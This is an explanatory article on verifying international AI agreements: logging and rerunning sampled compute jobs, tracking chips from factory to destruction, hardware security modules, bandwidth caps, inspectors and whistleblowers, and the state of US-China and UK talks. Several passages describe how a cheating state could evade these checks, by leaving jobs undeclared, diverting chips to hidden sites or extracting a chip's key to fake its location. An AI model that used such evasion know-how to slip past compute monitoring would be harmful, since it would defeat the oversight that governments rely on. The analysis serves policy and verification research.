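| National intelligence | Agencies spy on the other state | Other countries cannot easily check the findings |

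The chips' own security features would reveal the most, because they have direct access to the code and data. The chips would have to log every job, so that a state could not delete the record of a forbidden one. In a more ambitious version, the chips would run only licensed jobs. That would also let one country disable another's chips, so Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve disabling them.

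The security of these features has been poor so far. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered in its own and AMD's versions in 2024. One expert told the team that researchers had broken every dedicated security module they got hold of. Manufacturers usually can't repair a hardware flaw after a chip leaves the factory, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

Taps and sensors avoid some of this trouble because technicians can add them to existing chips. Both states would study the design beforehand and take apart randomly chosen devices to check for spying equipment. Precise measurements might require a device for every chip, which would mean millions of devices. One device per server rack would be cheaper but less exact.

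The three layers that depend on people need little new technology. OpenAI credited 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google credited 1,254 to its Gemini models. If each of 287 people had an independent 1 percent chance of reporting a violation, the chance of at least one report would be about 94 percent. For a hand-picked team of 20, it would be 18 percent. As AI automates more of the work of building AI, a cheating state will probably need smaller teams.

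### One check from start to finish

Suppose State A declares a data center with 20,000 H100 chips in 2,500 servers, and State B wants to check three months of its work.

1. **Declaration.** Inspectors count the chips, record their serial numbers and compare the building with its plans to rule out hidden rooms.
2. **Recording.** State A divides each server's work into one-hour jobs. For every job it publishes commitments to the weights, data and code, but keeps the contents to itself. In 90 days this produces 5.4 million records.
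3. **Sampling.** Once the commitments are public, the two states draw random numbers that neither controls and use them to select 5,000 jobs.
4. **Rerunning.** State A takes the files for those jobs to a small cluster of machines that State B supplied and guards. State A controls the building around the cluster and everything that leaves it. The machines check the files against the commitments, rerun the jobs and compare the results, allowing for nondeterminism.
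5. **Testing.** The verifier now knows which weights each job used. The same cluster tests the model for forbidden abilities, and only a short verdict leaves the building.
6. **Follow-up.** If something does not match, State B asks for an explanation. It can then demand a closer investigation, more intrusive checks or a pause in the data center's work.

Rerunning all 5,000 jobs would be cheap. Three servers could do it in the same 90 days for about $120,000, at $3 per chip-hour, though building and guarding the site would cost more. Large training runs would be harder to rerun because each server's work depends on data from the others, which the records would have to include.

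If one declared job in a thousand breaks the rule, the sampling formula gives

1 − 0.999^5,000 ≈ 99.3 percent

as the chance that the sample contains at least one violation. The verifier also has to recognize it. If the tests miss half of all violations, the chance of catching one falls to about 92 percent. Better tests might require an auditor who can follow up on surprising results, but every intermediate result that a human auditor sees could reveal secrets. Baker and colleagues suggest that AI agents might eventually do this work, since the two states could erase an agent's memory afterwards.

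State A could most easily evade the sample by filing no record. It could report 50 servers as idle while using them for a forbidden job, and the verifier would have nothing to rerun.

### Computing that nobody declares

To catch undeclared work in a known data center, the verifier compares the declared jobs with the computing that the chips did. Possible signs of undeclared work include declared jobs that took suspiciously long and chips that used more electricity than those jobs required. Network taps could reveal the constant exchange of data typical of large training runs.

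These measurements have to be accurate. If the estimate for the 20,000 chips could be off by 5 percent, State A could hide the work of 1,000 chips. Running at 40 percent of top speed for 90 days, those chips could perform about 3 × 10^24 operations, roughly the number used to train Kimi K2.

A sample of declared jobs cannot include jobs from an undeclared data center. Increasing the sample from 5,000 to 10,000 jobs would raise the chance of detection at declared sites to 99.995 percent but leave it at zero at a hidden site. The main proposal for detecting hidden sites is to track AI chips from the factory to their destruction. Suppose a factory's records list a million chips, and a state has diverted 20,000 of them to a hidden site. If inspectors choose 200 chips at random from the records and ask to see them, the chance that at least one is missing is 1 − 0.98^200, or about 98 percent.

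Sampling works here because the list comes from the factory. It fails if the state has a secret factory or if the records omit chips sold before the agreement. Inspectors would also need serial numbers that are hard to forge and a way to confirm that a missing chip really broke.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) describes ten methods for finding forbidden training and data centers, grouped by the cooperation they require. Some need little or no access to the suspected country, some need its permission, and others depend on rules about advanced hardware. To find a hidden site, a verifier starts with methods that need no permission, such as satellite images. Baker and colleagues consider these only a supplement, because a state can build underground or underwater. But the extra construction this requires involves more companies and workers, any of whom might reveal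 the site.

Spies and whistleblowers would probably matter most. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks civilian nuclear programs, has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies. If spying, whistleblowing and chip tracking each had an independent 30 percent chance of exposing a hidden data center, together they would have a 66 percent chance. The true figure would be lower, because the same secrecy protects a site from both whistleblowers and spies.

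### Keeping the weights in a few places

The design from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) relies more on inspectors. MIRI believes that building powerful AI under current conditions would most likely kill everyone. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by MIRI's Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, assumes that leaders have a strong political will to limit or halt development, and that well-resourced states may cheat. It mainly argues that physical access can often replace technology that doesn't exist yet. Inspectors could count chips and install cameras while engineers work on better methods.

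One method would let a chip prove roughly where it is. A server sends the chip a message, and the chip signs a reply with its private key. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within five milliseconds means the chip is at most 750 kilometers from the server. A state that extracted the key could put it in another device near the server and move the chip elsewhere.

Scher and Thiergart also suggest limiting how fast data can pass between groups of chips. A group of 128, for example, could have fast internal links but a slow connection to the outside. Training a model across many groups requires them to exchange corrections to the weights. For a model with 100 billion weights, one exchange might be 200 gigabytes, which would take more than 18 days to send at one megabit per second. The same connection could still carry enough text to serve many users. Even if a new training method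 reduced the data a thousandfold, 100,000 exchanges would take about five years. The limit would also slow the theft of weights, as in RAND's example of a capped data center.

A rule about how a model behaves in use may require watching every running copy. MIRI's *Summary*, published in March 2026, considers this possible if states can keep the weights in a few secure data centers, so that inspectors know where to look. The security would have to withstand the most capable states, which is roughly RAND's SL5. This approach also cannot work for a model whose weights are already public, so China would have to stop publishing its leading models.

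### Which promises are easiest to check

*Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 report from Oxford, identifies an uneven burden of proof as one of the main difficulties. A state can show that it did something by producing the evidence, but to show that it did not do something, it has to account for everything else it did. The four claims in Baker and colleagues' design illustrate this difference.

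| Promise | Claims to check |
|---|---|
| "We tested this model before we released it" | The first two |
| "Our declared data centers trained no model above the limit" | The first three |
| "Nobody in our country trained a model above the limit" | All four |

The first promise is a good place to begin because the verifier needs no information about hidden data centers, but it would do the least to reassure a state that fears a secret project. The Oxford report identifies a tradeoff between transparency and security, which affects even the easiest promise because the test exposes a valuable model to a rival's equipment.

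*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), written by Chinese and Western researchers, starts from safety commitments that both countries share. It describes three complementary approaches: oversight by inspectors and whistleblowers, proof, which cryptography can provide, and the use of infrastructure, such as chip tracking. The paper leaves the two countries to choose the arrangements together, with public authorities and industry. This is less ambitious than a finished blueprint, but a system designed by only one side would have little chance of adoption.

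### Warheads, chips and copies

Panda and McKeon (2026) point out in *Trust, but P(verify)* that people who borrow from nuclear history often confuse two kinds of checking. The IAEA looks inside a country for civilian nuclear material diverted to weapons. Arms control treaties let states check whether a rival is doing what both agreed. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the United States and the Soviet Union stationed inspectors outside each other's missile factories. The network that monitors for nuclear tests, by contrast, works entirely from a distance.

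The IAEA's accounting works because nuclear material cannot be copied. If ten kilograms of plutonium enter a plant and eight leave, two should still be there. An inspector can count chips in the same way. Krawec's *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* examines how each of the agency's tools might apply to AI.

Inspectors who watch a state dismantle a warhead know that it has one fewer. This method doesn't work for weights, because a state can delete a weights file in front of inspectors and keep other copies. A verifier can therefore use nuclear methods to limit the training of new models, but has no nuclear precedent for recovering an existing one.

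The comparison with chips also weakens over time. The IAEA treats about eight kilograms of plutonium as enough for one bomb, and that number stays fairly stable because it depends on physics. If the computing needed for a given AI ability kept halving every eight months, as Epoch AI estimated in 2024, a job that now takes 20,000 chips would take 2,500 in two years. Baker and colleagues accept that verification probably can't prevent violations forever. They see it as a way to watch the newest abilities while societies prepare defenses.

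Panda and McKeon consider politics a bigger obstacle than technology in the nuclear case and expect the same for AI. They also advise technical experts to prepare before an agreement seems likely. Baker reaches a similar conclusion in an earlier study, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023). Baker expects the foreseeable problems to become manageable if states first develop affordable hardware checks that protect secrets and set up a partial system that they can extend quickly when politics allows.

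### Readiness, cost and pilots

| Study | Main assumption | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Baker and colleagues | A cheating state can enlist its whole AI industry | Staff-based layers need little preparation; states could probably get around the technical ones until research advances |
| MIRI | Leaders strongly want an agreement | Inspections could start almost at once; most other methods need years of research |
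| *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* | Advanced AI needs thousands of specialized chips | Manageable after substantial preparation |
| Shih and colleagues | The two countries share some safety commitments | Varies by method; more research and testing needed |

Scher and Thiergart are more optimistic about a secure processor, attached to an AI chip, that can inspect the chip's memory and control which other chips it communicates with. They think engineers could design and test a version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips.

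Baker and colleagues found $4.1 million in grants for hardware of this kind in 2024 and an expected $2 million to $10 million for a somewhat wider field in 2025. Even using the upper figure for 2025, the two years' funding adds up to about a hundredth of one percent of the $120 billion it could cost to replace insecure chips.

Some pilot projects have begun. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, by the engineering company Amodo, describes its system, which combines network taps with a replay test on a rack of NVIDIA H200 chips. Lucid Computing, a startup, runs a test site with H100 servers where a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks and publishes the results, including failures. Lucid's results should be more informative, since Amodo has an interest in promoting its own equipment. The UK AI Security Institute has also tried confidential safety tests with Anthropic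 and the nonprofit OpenMined. These projects test the technology, but with the cooperation of the chips' owners. A closer model for checks between states would be the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites before their governments had agreed on how to verify limits on such tests.

### How much cheating a check has to catch

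People who think useful checks are near have two main arguments. First, inspectors, cameras and whistleblower programs already exist, so Scher and Thiergart conclude that states could probably verify many agreements even if they had to do so very soon. Second, cryptography may reduce the conflict between openness and secrecy. An essay in Lawfare argues that it would let the United States and China check a treaty without giving up their secrets. *If you can't trust then verify* presents Cankaya's proposal for checks inside data centers, designed on the assumption of complete distrust.

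The case against these designs is that a state has far more ways to cheat than a company. It can design flawed chips, threaten whistleblowers and build in secret. MIRI itself warns that indirect methods, such as inferring a chip's work from its power use, are hard to defend against a determined adversary. Cryptographic proofs also leave a gap, because they cover only the data that a state submits.

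The two sides often apply different standards. In 1988 the American negotiator Paul Nitze defined effective verification as the ability to detect a militarily significant violation in time to respond. By that standard, a check can miss small violations and still be worth having. A hidden site with 20,000 H100s would need about five months to perform 10^26 operations, so if an agency found it after three months, there would be about two months left to respond.

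Whether two months is enough depends on how much advantage a lead in AI gives. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance and let each other monitor them. If a small lead soon disappears and neither country wants to be surprised, both would benefit from the agreement. But if the first country to build a certain model gains a lasting advantage, each has a strong reason to hide its work, and a warning may come too late.

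A state could run a copy of a model's weights on a few chips that no proposed system would reliably find. The skeptics are right about that, but their case is weaker against checks on large training runs, which need thousands of chips, months of electricity and usually hundreds of people. A state would have to hide all of these at once. A government can benefit from such checks before the technical layers are secure, provided it does not treat an inspection that finds nothing as proof that no secret project exists.

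### Where the talks stand

US-China talks have not covered inspections. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in New York on September 20, 2026. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that chip export controls were not discussed. During Xi Jinping's state visit that week, the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and set up a channel for reporting incidents. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) note in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

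The American and Chinese texts quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) use different terms for the subject. The American text refers to "Super Intelligence", President Trump's preferred term for AI, while the Chinese text refers to AI. The difference may be harmless in a promise to talk, but under a treaty that limits certain models, inspectors would need one definition.

Bessent said in a November 10 speech that the U.S.-China dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before deployment and keep them under human oversight (EconoTimes, *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*, 2026). A week later, it was still unclear what would trigger an alert, who would staff the planned incident channel and what would happen after a warning (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). The next round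 of talks was due in November, but by early December there was no public sign that it had taken place.

An alert channel depends on each side being willing to report its own problems, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board has warned that self-reporting does not replace outside checks. But the channel could be a modest start. If a stolen model caused an incident, an alert could include a hash of the model's weights, and the other country could search its data centers for exact copies without learning anything else about the model.

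Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* identifies a practical obstacle in China, where many agencies have a role but none has clear authority to evaluate the risks of frontier models. It predicts that a process lasting at least one to two years will produce a flexible set of arrangements, such as contacts between technical experts, rather than a single arms control treaty.

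Britain is pursuing a wider agreement, the Manchester Compact, which Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed on November 30. It is to be negotiated while Britain leads the G20 in 2027. EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) lists human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks among the compact's aims. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government is giving the agreement priority over a dedicated AI law at home. If the compact's safety checks applied only to models that countries declare, verifiers could begin without first having to find hidden data centers. They would still have to confirm that the weights they tested were the ones companies later deployed.
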